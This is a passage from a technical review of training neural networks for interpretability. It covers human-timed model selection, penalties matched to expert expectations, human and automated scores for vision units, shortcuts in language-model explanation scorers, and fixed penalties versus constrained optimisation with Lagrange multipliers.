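The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar models have similar response times. Two decision trees count as similar if they rely on the same features to similar degrees. Suppose the process predicts 12 seconds for one tree, with an uncertainty of 1 second, and 14 seconds for another, with an uncertainty of 5 seconds. Subtracting the uncertainty from each prediction gives 11 and 9, so people test the second tree next. It is probably slower than the first, but it has a better chance of being much faster than predicted.

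Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds of this search on each of two datasets, one on whether mushrooms are edible and one on whether people in a census earn more than $50,000 a year. Response times fell as each search went on. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and on one that used the fewest features for the census data. No single proxy would have picked the preferred tree in both cases. People responded about as quickly to the final trees as to the trees that scored best on the computed proxies, so the advantage of asking people was not having to know the right proxy beforehand.

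The team also ran simulations, without participants, to measure how much worse the chosen model could be when the proxy was wrong. They compared average path length, the number of features on a path, the total number of nodes and the total number of features. The best model by one measure sometimes ranked far down by another. Computing the right measure on a small sample of inputs could also be better than computing the wrong one accurately on a thousand. A rough measurement from a few people may therefore be more useful than an exact count of something people don't care about. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees, although a penalty on path length favors shorter ones.

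The human evidence is limited. The participants were machine learning researchers, and the team stopped recruiting through Amazon Mechanical Turk after response times in a pilot varied too much between people. Practice could explain some of the improvement, although one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster, which is small compared with the differences between models.

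People tested only decision trees. For neural networks, the method fits a small tree to the network's behaviour around each input and would time people on that tree. If all the predictions around an input are nearly the same, the tree has nothing to separate, and the input gets the maximum score. A network can therefore score well by having few inputs near the boundary between its classes, even if its behaviour at that boundary is complicated. Lage and colleagues tried this version on networks that predicted forest types, but used computed proxies instead of participants.

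The search also selects among finished models without adjusting their weights, so if none of the several hundred candidates is easy to follow, it can only return the least difficult one. A loss term could in principle steer training towards a network that is easier to follow, but response times provide no gradient.

### Penalising predictions that a user would not expect

Explainable empirical risk minimisation, a method from Alexander Jung and colleagues, penalises predictions that a given user would not expect. It adds this penalty, Ω, to the empirical risk, which is the average task loss on the training data. Interpretability then depends on the user as well as the network. A specialist and a medical student would expect different predictions, so the same network could have a low Ω for one and a high Ω for the other.

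Rachidi, Bozorgpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe a medical application in *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*. They trained networks to predict whether patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would die within five years of diagnosis. The data covered 812 patients at Helsinki University Hospital, of whom 417 died within that time. The inputs were age, 16 blood measurements and the percentage of plasma cells in the bone marrow.

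Their first penalty compares the network's predicted risk h with the risk g from a logistic regression that uses only age and the level of an enzyme, lactate dehydrogenase. For each patient, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probabilities:

g ln(g/h) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − h))

If the simple model and the network both give a patient a 70% risk, the penalty is zero. If the network gives 90% instead, the penalty is about 0.15. Tree regularisation also measures closeness to a small model, but it fits that model to the network, whereas here the simple model is fixed in advance and the penalty pushes the network towards it.

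The second penalty uses an established system that sorts patients into three stages. For each patient, it adds the squared difference between the predicted risk of death and the actual death rate in that patient's stage. These rates were 16.2%, 54.6% and 69.8%, so a predicted risk of 90% for a patient in the middle stage adds (0.90 − 0.546)², or about 0.13.

| Model | Accuracy on 122 test patients |
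|---|---|
| Logistic regression with two features | 0.697 |
| Network without a penalty | 0.689 |
| Network trained on the stage penalty alone | 0.631 |
| Best penalised network | 0.721 |

The gain is too small to rely on. Of 122 test patients, the best penalised network got about 88 right, compared with 84 for the ordinary network and 85 for the two-feature formula. It was also the best of many networks trained with different values of λ and compared on the same test patients. Keeping the network close to the two-feature formula lowered accuracy only slightly, but the stage penalty lowered it more for most values of λ. Nearly three-quarters of the patients were in the middle stage, and a strong penalty pushes the network to give all of them the same risk.

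Rachidi and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with SHAP values. In networks trained with the first penalty, age ranked first and the enzyme second at every penalty strength the team tried. With the stage penalty, the top two were the enzyme and albumin, a blood protein, both of which the staging system uses. These rankings are weak evidence because, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, SHAP values can misrepresent how a network responds to a feature. More importantly, nobody asked a doctor what to expect. An automated search picked the two features for their predictive accuracy, and the stages came from published rules. The penalties therefore measure agreement with medical convention, which may be close to what a specialist expects, but the team didn't check.

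### How well people understand a single unit

A model that stands in for human judges has to be trained on human judgments. The largest collection of these comes from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which tested how well people can tell what a single unit in an image network responds to.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that had the opposite effect. They then saw two new images, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. If the first nine images all show striped animals and one of the new images is a zebra, the choice is easy. If the nine have nothing obvious in common, the participant has to guess. The unit's score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 0.5.

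Zimmermann and colleagues collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks. The responses covered 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 people judging each unit. The average score was around 0.8 for most of the networks. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, even though some classified images far more accurately. The researchers conclude that scale alone will not make networks interpretable and that designers will have to optimise for interpretability explicitly.

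A score of 0.8 overstates how well people understand a unit, because the test images came from the extremes of the unit's activity. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile, people's accuracy fell sharply. Participants had mostly learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, and knew much less about its ordinary behaviour.

These responses are too expensive to use as a training signal. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units once would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, and the next training step would change the units. The team released its data so that others could build an automatic measure, and hoped that researchers would eventually use one to train networks.

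### Replacing the participant with a similarity model

*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces such a measure, the machine interpretability score. It keeps the same task but replaces the participant with DreamSim, a program its developers had already tuned to match people's judgements of how alike two images are.

Let E⁺ be the reference images that activate the unit strongly and E⁻ those that do the opposite. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and the images in E. For each new image, the program computes how much closer it is to the first set than to the second:

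Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The probability of a correct choice depends on the difference between the two new images:

p = σ(α × (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

Here q⁺ is the image that activates the unit more, and σ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The constant α sets how strongly a given difference affects p. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 tasks with different images.

Suppose the strongly activating image has a similarity of 0.60 to the first set and 0.30 to the second, so Δ is 0.30. The other image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, so its Δ is −0.05. The difference is 0.35. With α = 6.25, p is about 0.90. (The paper gives α as 0.16. Its similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a probability above about 0.66, and the paper reports scores of 0.99. The scores make sense if 0.16 is a divisor, which is the same as multiplying by 6.25.)

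α is the only number in the program fitted to the human data, and the team set it using only 5% of the units that people had judged. Across all the judged units, the machine's scores and people's scores had a correlation of 0.80. The team estimates that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82, because each unit's human score is an average of about 30 answers and partly reflects luck. For averages over whole networks, where luck matters less, the correlation was 0.98.

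A correlation with existing data could still fail on new units, so Zimmermann and colleagues made predictions first and tested people afterwards. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest among those nobody had yet judged. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group averaged 0.63 in one and 0.59 in the other. They then gave the original task to 236 participants, who did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. The participants' results were close to the predicted values.

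The team next scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. Much of the variation came from the worst units, and some networks had a distinct group of units scoring near 0.5 that looked mostly uninterpretable. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of a little over −0.5. Wider layers tended to have higher scores, which fits the idea that units in wider layers don't have to share features.

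The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then slowly fell while accuracy kept improving. If other networks behave the same way, an interpretability term would have to work against the task loss for most of training. The network also scored well above 0.5 before training. A unit with random weights might respond to a colour or a texture, so the images that activate it most strongly would look alike. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the unit does anything useful.

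The score also has the same limits as the human task. It uses extreme images, on which people do best, and it measures each unit separately. A network could have 7,000 easily recognised units and still combine them in a way that nobody can follow.

### Whether a network can train on the machine score

The machine interpretability score as defined has no useful gradient, because the network affects it only through the choice of images, although every later step is smooth. Suppose a gradient step raises a unit's activity on one of its nine strongest images from 8.1 to 8.2. The same nine images remain at the top, so DreamSim compares the same pictures and the score does not change. The score changes only when another image replaces one of the nine, and then it jumps. The count of nonzero weights has the same problem.

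A smooth relaxation of the score looks possible. The program could give every image a weight that rises with the unit's activity, instead of selecting a fixed number of the most activating images, so that a small change in activity would always move the score a little. Zimmermann and colleagues call a differentiable approximation valuable for training interpretable networks, but they leave it to future work and use the score only to measure networks.

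The correlation of 0.80 holds for units that ordinary training produced. It might not hold for a network trained on the score, because gradient descent would make whatever changes raise the score, including ones that exploit DreamSim's mistakes.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a related set of measures. The method converts each unit's example images into vectors that represent their meaning, then computes how clear their common theme is, how many separate meanings they contain, and how similar or redundant different units are. The researchers propose using these measures to improve models as well as rate them, and compared them with human perception in user studies.

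### Testing the common proxies on people

Most interpretability terms still use a property of the network, so their usefulness depends on whether that property predicts human performance. The evidence is best for the number of steps in a model's calculation. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks by hand. Each participant calculated a model's answer for one input, then gave the answer after a small change to the input, without blanks for redoing the calculation.

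The proxy was the number of operations a computer performs to reach the answer. Each question in a decision tree takes about three operations: one to look up a value, one to check whether the path has ended and one to choose a branch. In the paper's example, an answer five questions deep took 17 operations and one ten questions deep took 32. The count can also include the multiplications and additions in a neural network, so unlike path length, it can be used to compare different kinds of model.

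People took longer and got fewer answers right as the number of operations rose. They did better with trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks, and they could not simulate the largest networks. The networks were tiny, with three hidden units and at most five input features. The result supports penalizing the number of operations when the goal is simulatability. It is little evidence for doing so in networks with millions of operations, because every version of such a network has far more operations than people can simulate.

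Slack and colleagues describe six earlier experiments by Lage and others, with 900 participants in total, on sets of if-then rules. More complicated rules made people slower but had no significant effect on their accuracy. This is a problem for a prior based only on response times, since people might understand a model just as well even if it takes them longer to read. The formula also has no term for wrong answers, so a model that people misread quickly would get a high score.

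Simulating a model is also different from catching its mistakes, which is what a hospital worried about the asthma rule would need. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured the two separately in randomised experiments. Slack and colleagues reported that participants simulated a model best when they could see its inner calculations. People who simulate a model well may still miss a bad prediction, so a proxy tested on one task needs a separate test on the other.

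Sparse activity has less support than step counts. A unit that is active on only a few images might be easier to identify because it might respond to something specific. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues compared people's scores with the share of a unit's values that were zero or below, and with the share of images on which the whole unit was inactive. Neither had a meaningful relationship with how well people understood the unit. They also tested local contrast, on the theory that activity concentrated in one part of an image would be easier to spot, and found correlations between −0.24 and 0.14 depending on the network.

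This evidence counts against using sparse activity to measure how easily people can name a unit. It doesn't test sparse weights or small circuits, which are supposed to help people trace connections between units. It also compares units within ordinary networks, and units in a network trained for sparsity might differ.

Support for straightness as a measure of interpretability is mixed. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Don't trust your eyes* that units with simpler, more linear behaviour would be easier to interpret. They started from images that strongly activated a unit and repeatedly changed them to activate it more. If a unit is close to linear, the best direction of change stays nearly the same from one step to the next, so the angle between successive directions measures how much the unit's response curves.

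Across 84 units of GoogLeNet, a smaller angle went with a higher human score (rank correlation −0.36), but only for the first few steps. A second measure, the distance between the images along the way and a straight line from start to finish, had almost no correlation with the score (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary and suggest training networks to be more linear, then checking whether people understand them better. ExpO already penalises nonlinearity, and its user study found a benefit, though for predicted house prices rather than single units.

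### Language models as scorers

To score units in a language model, researchers usually use another language model in place of a person. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model reads passages that activate a unit and writes an explanation, such as "words about the sea". A scoring model then uses the explanation to make predictions, and their accuracy is the unit's score. Averaging over many units gives a score for the whole network.

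In the version OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts the unit's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. If the unit's activity on four tokens is 0, 0, 5 and 1 and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 4 and 0, the correlation is 0.98. With the explanation and predictions held fixed, the correlation varies smoothly with the unit's activity, so gradient descent could in principle change a unit to fit its explanation better.

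Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI, uses simpler questions and costs about 150 times less. In its detection method, the scorer judges whether the explanation applies to a passage. In its fuzzing method, the scorer judges whether marked tokens in the passage fit the explanation.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, preprint, October 2026) tested the assumption behind these scores, that a good score requires a good explanation, using simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the text. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a website that stores explanations and scores. Its fuzzing examples of an active feature are 17 tokens long, cut so that the strongest activity usually falls on the ninth token. Marks on these examples therefore nearly always include the ninth token, while marks on inactive examples almost never do, so a rule that answers "yes" whenever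 the ninth token is marked is right nearly every time.

| Test data | Measure | Language model with the explanation | Rule without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 features | Balanced accuracy | 0.838 | 0.979 |
| OpenAI, 400 neurons | Correlation | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| Ordinary text cut at random points, 49 features | Correlation | 0.331 | 0.015 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on active and inactive examples, so guessing gives 0.5. The OpenAI files list each neuron's most active passages first, and the shortcut for them is to predict activity in the first five. Chen thought of that rule after seeing the data, which makes its result less convincing.

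The Neuronpedia result also depends on marks that Chen reconstructed from the program's code, because the site doesn't store which tokens were marked. If the marks on inactive examples were instead in random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. However, a rule that uses only the number of marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969.

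Chen proves a limit on how much any rule of this kind can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the marks on active and inactive examples. It is 0 if the marks follow the same pattern in both and 1 if the patterns never overlap. Suppose the ninth token has a mark in 95% of active examples and 5% of inactive ones. For a rule that checks only that token, TV is 0.90 and the limit is 0.95. If a test's designers give both kinds of example the same pattern of marks, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing.

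Language models may not take the shortcut even though it exists. They rarely followed it on examples where it differed from the right answer, but there were only 16 of these per scorer. Chen also compared one scorer's results on Neuronpedia's passages and on ordinary text. Scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages for 44 of 49 features, but the two rankings of the features had a correlation of 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the shortcut changed the order. Published scores may therefore be too high but still rank features fairly well.

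On the ordinary text, the same scorer's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen gave it explanations of other features, so it was clearly using the explanations. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best result from a rule that ignores the explanation. Explanation utility makes the same correction for people by subtracting what they can predict without an explanation.

The danger is greater for a scorer trained to produce these scores, which a loss term would probably require. Chen trained a small one on Neuronpedia's passages, and its score fell by 63% on ordinary text. A second copy, trained without explanations, reached 83% of the first copy's score on new passages like Neuronpedia's.

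## Weighing the interpretability term against the task loss

Training minimizes task loss + λ × Ω, where Ω is the chosen interpretability measure. The weight λ sets how much the task loss can rise in return for lowering Ω by one unit. If Ω counts the spam filter's nonzero weights and λ = 0.1, removing one of them lowers the total loss as long as cross-entropy rises by less than 0.1.

The value of λ means little without the units of Ω. If Ω is the fraction of weights that are nonzero instead of the number, removing one of the filter's two weights lowers Ω by 0.5, so λ has to be 0.2 to keep the same penalty per weight. In a network with a million weights, each removal lowers the fraction by a millionth, so the same penalty requires a λ of 100,000. Summing the task loss over 100 examples instead of averaging it makes it 100 times larger, so λ also has to be 100 times larger to keep the same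 balance.

Values of λ from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a larger value doesn't mean that a team cared more about interpretability. Wu and colleagues used values up to 1,000 for path length on their toy task, Di Cecco removed most interactions with a λ of 0.1, and Gao and colleagues began their search for circuits at 0.0001 per node. Researchers usually train a network at many values of λ and keep the one they like best. This multiplies the computation needed for training, and the search can go wrong, as Hammer and colleagues suspected it had on their dataset with 1,636 features.

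### A model that no λ selects

Even a perfect search over λ can miss the best model. Say that training could produce any of three models:

| Model | Task loss | Ω | Total at λ = 0.005 | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 10 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.27 | 5 | 0.295 | 0.320 | 0.370 |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 0.305 | 0.310 | 0.320 |

All three lie on the Pareto front, the set of models that no available model beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. B's Ω is five units lower than A's, but its task loss is 0.07 higher, so B has a lower total than A only if λ is above 0.014. C's Ω is four units lower than B's and its task loss is 0.03 higher, so B has a lower total than C only if λ is below 0.0075. No λ meets both conditions, so B never has the lowest total. As λ rises, the model with the lowest total changes directly from A to C at about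 0.011.

A constraint avoids this difficulty. Minimizing the task loss subject to Ω ≤ 5 excludes A and selects B, which has a lower task loss than C.

This happens because B lies above the straight line from A to C on a chart of task loss against Ω. At Ω = 5, the line passes through a task loss of about 0.256, while B's is 0.27. A weighted sum can only select models on or below such lines. If B's task loss were 0.25, any λ between 0.01 and 0.0125 would select it. *Efficient and Sparse Neural Networks by Pruning Weights* (2020) explains that the best model under a weighted sum with positive weights always lies on the Pareto front, but that varying the weights is guaranteed to reach the whole front only if the problem is convex. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Neural network losses are generally not convex.

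### Setting a limit and letting λ adjust

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that researchers should stop using fixed penalties for any requirement with a clear target. Their main example is a smooth version of the three-model problem. In simplified form, a number x between 0 and π/2 describes the model, the task loss is cos x and the penalised quantity is sin x. Any fixed λ below 1 leads to x = π/2, where the task loss is 0 and the penalised quantity is 1. Any λ above 1 leads to x = 0, where the task loss is 1 and the penalised quantity is 0. If the penalised quantity must not exceed 0.5, the lowest possible task loss is 0.87, at x ≈ 0.52, but no fixed λ leads to that x.

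The method they recommend adjusts λ during training. In this role λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and the objective becomes

task loss + λ × (Ω − limit)

Each training step changes the network's weights to lower this quantity, then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (Ω − limit))

where η is a small step size. With a limit of 5 and η = 0.001, a network with Ω = 10 raises λ by 0.005 per step. At Ω = 6 the increase is only 0.001, and at Ω = 4 λ falls by 0.001. It settles when Ω equals the limit, or at zero if the network stays within the limit without any pressure. The user chooses a limit in the units of Ω, and training finds the exchange rate.

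This plain version still fails on the three-model example. If training always moved to the best model for the current λ, it would choose A until λ passed 0.011, then C, which would bring λ down again, then A, and never B. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that the plain rule does not converge on their own example either, and recommend damping the changes in λ. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025), by two members of the same team, shows that a common form of damping is equivalent to an older method that also penalises the square of the violation. *Inequality-Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control* (2026) uses this version of the older method:

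task loss + (1/2σ) × (max(0, λ + σ × (Ω − limit))² − λ²)

When λ = 0, this is the task loss plus σ/2 times the square of any excess over the limit. With σ = 0.01, the totals are 0.325 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.30 for C, so training selects B. Having Ω far below the limit no longer lowers C's total. With damping, Ramirez and colleagues recover the right answer to their example at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

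They also trained a classifier under the constraint that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 weakest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six strongest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for updating the multiplier, 15 of the runs reached the target. Accuracy at the 70% limit was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to that limit. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked. Updating the multiplier added about 5% to the training time in this experiment and under 2% in a test on sparse networks.

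The classifier's constraint was unrelated to interpretability. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022), by some of the same researchers, is closer to the subject. It uses the random gates of Louizos and colleagues but sets the level of sparsity as a constraint, because tuning a penalty to reach a chosen level takes a lot of trial and error.

### The case for fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues discuss the objection that a penalty may suit a proxy with no clear threshold, which describes most interpretability terms. Wu and colleagues estimate that people may be able to follow a path length of up to 10, but 10 is not a sharp cutoff. Draye and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting the task loss and minimizing Ω within that limit. A hospital, for example, may know how much accuracy it can give up even if it can't say how many questions a doctor can follow.

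Fixed penalties are also simple, and they often work. *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, finds that the vast majority of deep learning with more than one loss uses a plain weighted sum. *AutoScale* (2025) cites many large experiments in which fixed weights matched or beat more complicated ways of training one network on several tasks. But those experiments compared methods for balancing tasks and did not test whether a network met a stated limit.

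*Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) gives one explanation for why moderate penalties work. If the true multiplier is small, the constraint barely conflicts with the data, and the penalised solution is close to the constrained one. According to the paper, this reasoning may fail for deep networks, which can have far more parameters than observations.

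Constrained training is harder to get right, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is rare in practice for that reason. The theory is more encouraging. *CG4AI* (2026) cites a result that, in networks with more parameters than they need, multiplier methods can come close both to meeting the constraints and to the best solution that meets them. A network can still meet a constraint on the training data but violate it on new data, though a penalty doesn't protect against that either.

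The objections support using a penalty when a user's preference is vague, but they don't weaken the case for a limit when the user has a real requirement. If a regulator demanded that every decision follow from at most ten questions, choosing λ by trial and error would be a poor way to comply.

### Raising λ during training

A designer can also start with a small λ and raise it, so that the network learns the task before the pressure to simplify becomes strong. In *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), when the penalty weight was fixed at 1 from the start, the network's main loss was substantially higher early in training than with no penalty. A learned multiplier avoided most of this harm. Parekh and colleagues added their loss terms over several epochs because introducing them all at once worked badly.

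Schedules have a second purpose when the penalty is the square of the excess over a limit. The slope of a squared penalty is close to zero near the limit, so the task loss can always push the network slightly over. If each extra unit of Ω lowers the task loss by 0.01 and the penalty is σ/2 × excess², the two effects balance at an excess of 0.01/σ. With a limit of 5, Ω ends at 6 when σ is 0.01, at 5.1 when σ is 0.1 and at 5.01 when σ is 1. A squared penalty generally meets the limit exactly only as its weight grows without bound, and *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) gives this as the motivation for raising the weight during training. A penalty proportional to the excess can meet the limit at a finite weight, in this example any weight above 0.01.

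Starting with a very large σ would cause numerical problems, so the usual schedule multiplies σ by a fixed factor after each round of training, up to a cap. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) proves that a method of this type converges for constrained learning problems. A schedule doesn't help the ordinary penalty in the three-model example, because the best model still changes directly from A to C as λ rises.

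### Concept models with a side channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) studies a design in which the trade-off is unusually visible. A concept bottleneck might first predict whether an image shows whiskers and a tail, then predict "cat" from those concepts alone. If the concepts leave out something the task needs, accuracy suffers. Many designs therefore add a side channel, extra units that carry information from the image to the prediction without passing through the concepts. This restores accuracy but also allows the network to ignore the concepts.

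To measure how far it does so, Debot and Marra run the network in two modes. The default mode uses both the concepts and the side channel. In bottleneck mode, the side channel holds a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data, so only the concepts can affect the prediction. The Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS, is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same answer. If they agree on 600 of 1,000 test images, SIS is 60%. (The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this case, but the inequality it uses gives about 56% to 64%.)

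SIS counts rounded answers, so it has no useful gradient. The training loss uses a surrogate:

task loss + α × concept loss + β × D

The concept loss measures errors in predicting the concepts, D is the gap between the probabilities that the two modes produce, and β has the same role as λ. D can be the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the difference between the two probabilities of yes. If the modes give 0.90 and 0.60, D is 0.30 even though both answers are yes. If they give 0.55 and 0.45, D is only 0.10 but the answers differ. A change can therefore improve the surrogate while making SIS worse.

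Debot and Marra tested five designs on two datasets. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The networks had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive from concepts such as blond hair and a beard, which don't contain enough information to make these predictions. In MNIST-Addition, the networks had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits themselves, which are sufficient. The researchers trained each design with 13 values of β, from 0 to 5, and three layer sizes, then plotted accuracy against SIS for the networks on the Pareto front.

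Networks trained only for accuracy had low SIS, even on MNIST-Addition, where designs whose final step was a neural network could have solved the task from the concepts alone. With the penalty, these designs reached almost the same high accuracy without relying on the side channel. On CelebA the curves showed a real trade-off, although in places SIS could rise with little loss of accuracy. For the design with a linear final step, the most accurate network trained with the penalty scored 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights in the unpenalised network belonged to unnamed side-channel units, whereas those in the penalised network belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

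Designs with a linear or rule-based final step did badly on MNIST-Addition. The very accurate ones depended entirely on the side channel, and those that didn't depend on it at all were very inaccurate. A linear formula can't compute some combinations of concepts. For example, it can't detect when exactly one of two concepts is present unless the side channel supplies that combination. Making the final step easier to interpret can therefore make the network rely more on the side channel, which people can't interpret.

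Intermediate networks could exist even though none appeared, because the researchers varied β in a weighted sum and such networks might, like B, lie where no β selects them. Debot and Marra's explanation is still plausible, since replacing the rule-learning part of one design gave near-perfect accuracy and SIS on the same task.

The penalty was also compared with two other methods that encourage the use of concepts. Switching off the side channel at random during training raised SIS only as far as it could without lowering accuracy, and training the concepts to predict the answer separately raised it only slightly. The penalised networks also responded better when a person corrected their predicted concepts. But SIS doesn't measure whether the concepts are useful or whether the final step is readable, and a network that gives the same answer to every image would score 100%.

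### Combining the gradients instead of the losses

Other methods change the direction of each training step. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods that balance the sizes of the losses from those that balance their gradients. Fouladi and Rahmani (2026) apply gradient balancing to an interpretability term in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*.

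Their term penalises a network for ranking features differently from an expert. They compute each feature's share of the total attribution using a version of Integrated Gradients for data that change over time. The result is a score between −1 and 1. For each pair that the expert has ranked, d is the score of the feature that should matter more minus the score of the other, averaged over a batch. The expert also gives a minimum gap ε and a maximum gap δ. The loss for the pair is

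max(ε − d, 0) + max(d − δ, 0)

and Ω is the average over all pairs. This is a hinge loss, which is zero inside the permitted range and rises in a straight line outside it. Say that a patient's age should outweigh their postcode by between 0.1 and 0.4. Scores of 0.50 and 0.20 give d = 0.30 and no loss. Scores of 0.35 and 0.30 give d = 0.05 and a loss of 0.05. Scores of 0.70 and 0.10 give d = 0.60 and a loss of 0.20.

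Let g₁ be the gradient of the task loss and g₂ the gradient of Ω. If their dot product is zero or positive, the method steps against the weighted average λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂, which lowers both losses. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a step against a weighted average can lower one loss while raising the other. For example, if g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), their unweighted average is (1.5, 0.5). The dot product of this average with g₂ is −1, so a small step against it raises Ω.

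In that case the method first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²)g₂
g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖²)g₁

Here g₁′ is (2, 2) and g₂′ is (0, 1). The method steps against λg₂′ + (1 − λ)g₁′, which is (1, 1.5) for λ = 0.5. Its dot products with g₁ and g₂ are 4 and 0.5, so a small enough step lowers both losses. Fouladi and Rahmani allow λ to be fixed, follow a schedule or depend on the gradients. A high λ favours the task when the gradients agree but favours interpretability when they conflict.

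Training stops at a point where no small step lowers both losses. The method therefore never raises the task loss to lower Ω, a tradeoff that λ controls in the ordinary formula. It also can't simplify a network that has finished training on the task, because it stops when either gradient is close to zero. The proof of convergence also has a gap. It treats the combined direction as the steepest one that lowers both losses for every value of λ, but different values give different directions and only one can be the steepest.

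The one experiment used synthetic data with ten features. A small neural network acted as the teacher, and its ranking of the features replaced the expert's. The researchers then trained two linear models, one on the task loss alone and the other with the new method. Over five runs, the mean squared error on validation data averaged 1,004 for the task-loss model, 292 for the new-method model and 1.8 for the teacher. Ω was 0.0004 for the task-loss model and 0.0005 for the new-method model, so the new method did not improve Ω, the quantity it was designed to improve.

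The ordinary model in Fouladi and Rahmani's experiment probably had higher error because it had not finished training. They attribute the other model's lower error to the expert ranking and suggest that the ordinary model settled in a worse minimum, but squared error for a linear model has no separate, worse minima. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that the interpretability term improves accuracy. The term also inherits the weakness that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for Integrated Gradients.

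### Whether interpretability has to cost accuracy

These methods all assume a tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) ask when that tradeoff exists. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone can sort the available models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones, and that training then picks the interpretable model with the fewest errors on the training data.

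The error of the chosen model on new data has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing with limited data, which can make a worse model look best. Restricting the set to interpretable models can never lower the approximation error, since the best interpretable model is also in the full set. But a smaller set leaves less room to fit noise, so it may lower the estimation error. Accuracy improves if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises.

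Suppose the best model in the full set is wrong on 5% of cases and the best interpretable model is wrong on 8%. With 500 training examples, estimation error might add 10 percentage points for the full set and 3 for the interpretable set, so restricting the choice to interpretable models lowers the total error from 15% to 11%. With a million examples, estimation error is close to zero for both sets, and the restriction raises the total error from about 5% to about 8%. If the best interpretable model also had an error of 5%, the restriction would not raise the error with any amount of data.

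A standard bound makes "enough data" more precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error is at most of the order of

√((V + ln(1/δ))/m)

where m is the number of training examples and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set of models can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of the interpretable set is never larger than that of the full set. When m is far larger than the full set's V, estimation error is small for both and the restriction has little left to improve.

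One exception is a larger set whose best model makes almost no errors, because its estimation error can shrink in proportion to V/m instead of √(V/m). With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, a full set of this kind with V = 100 has a bound of 0.01, while an interpretable set with V = 10 whose best model does make errors has a bound of about 0.03.

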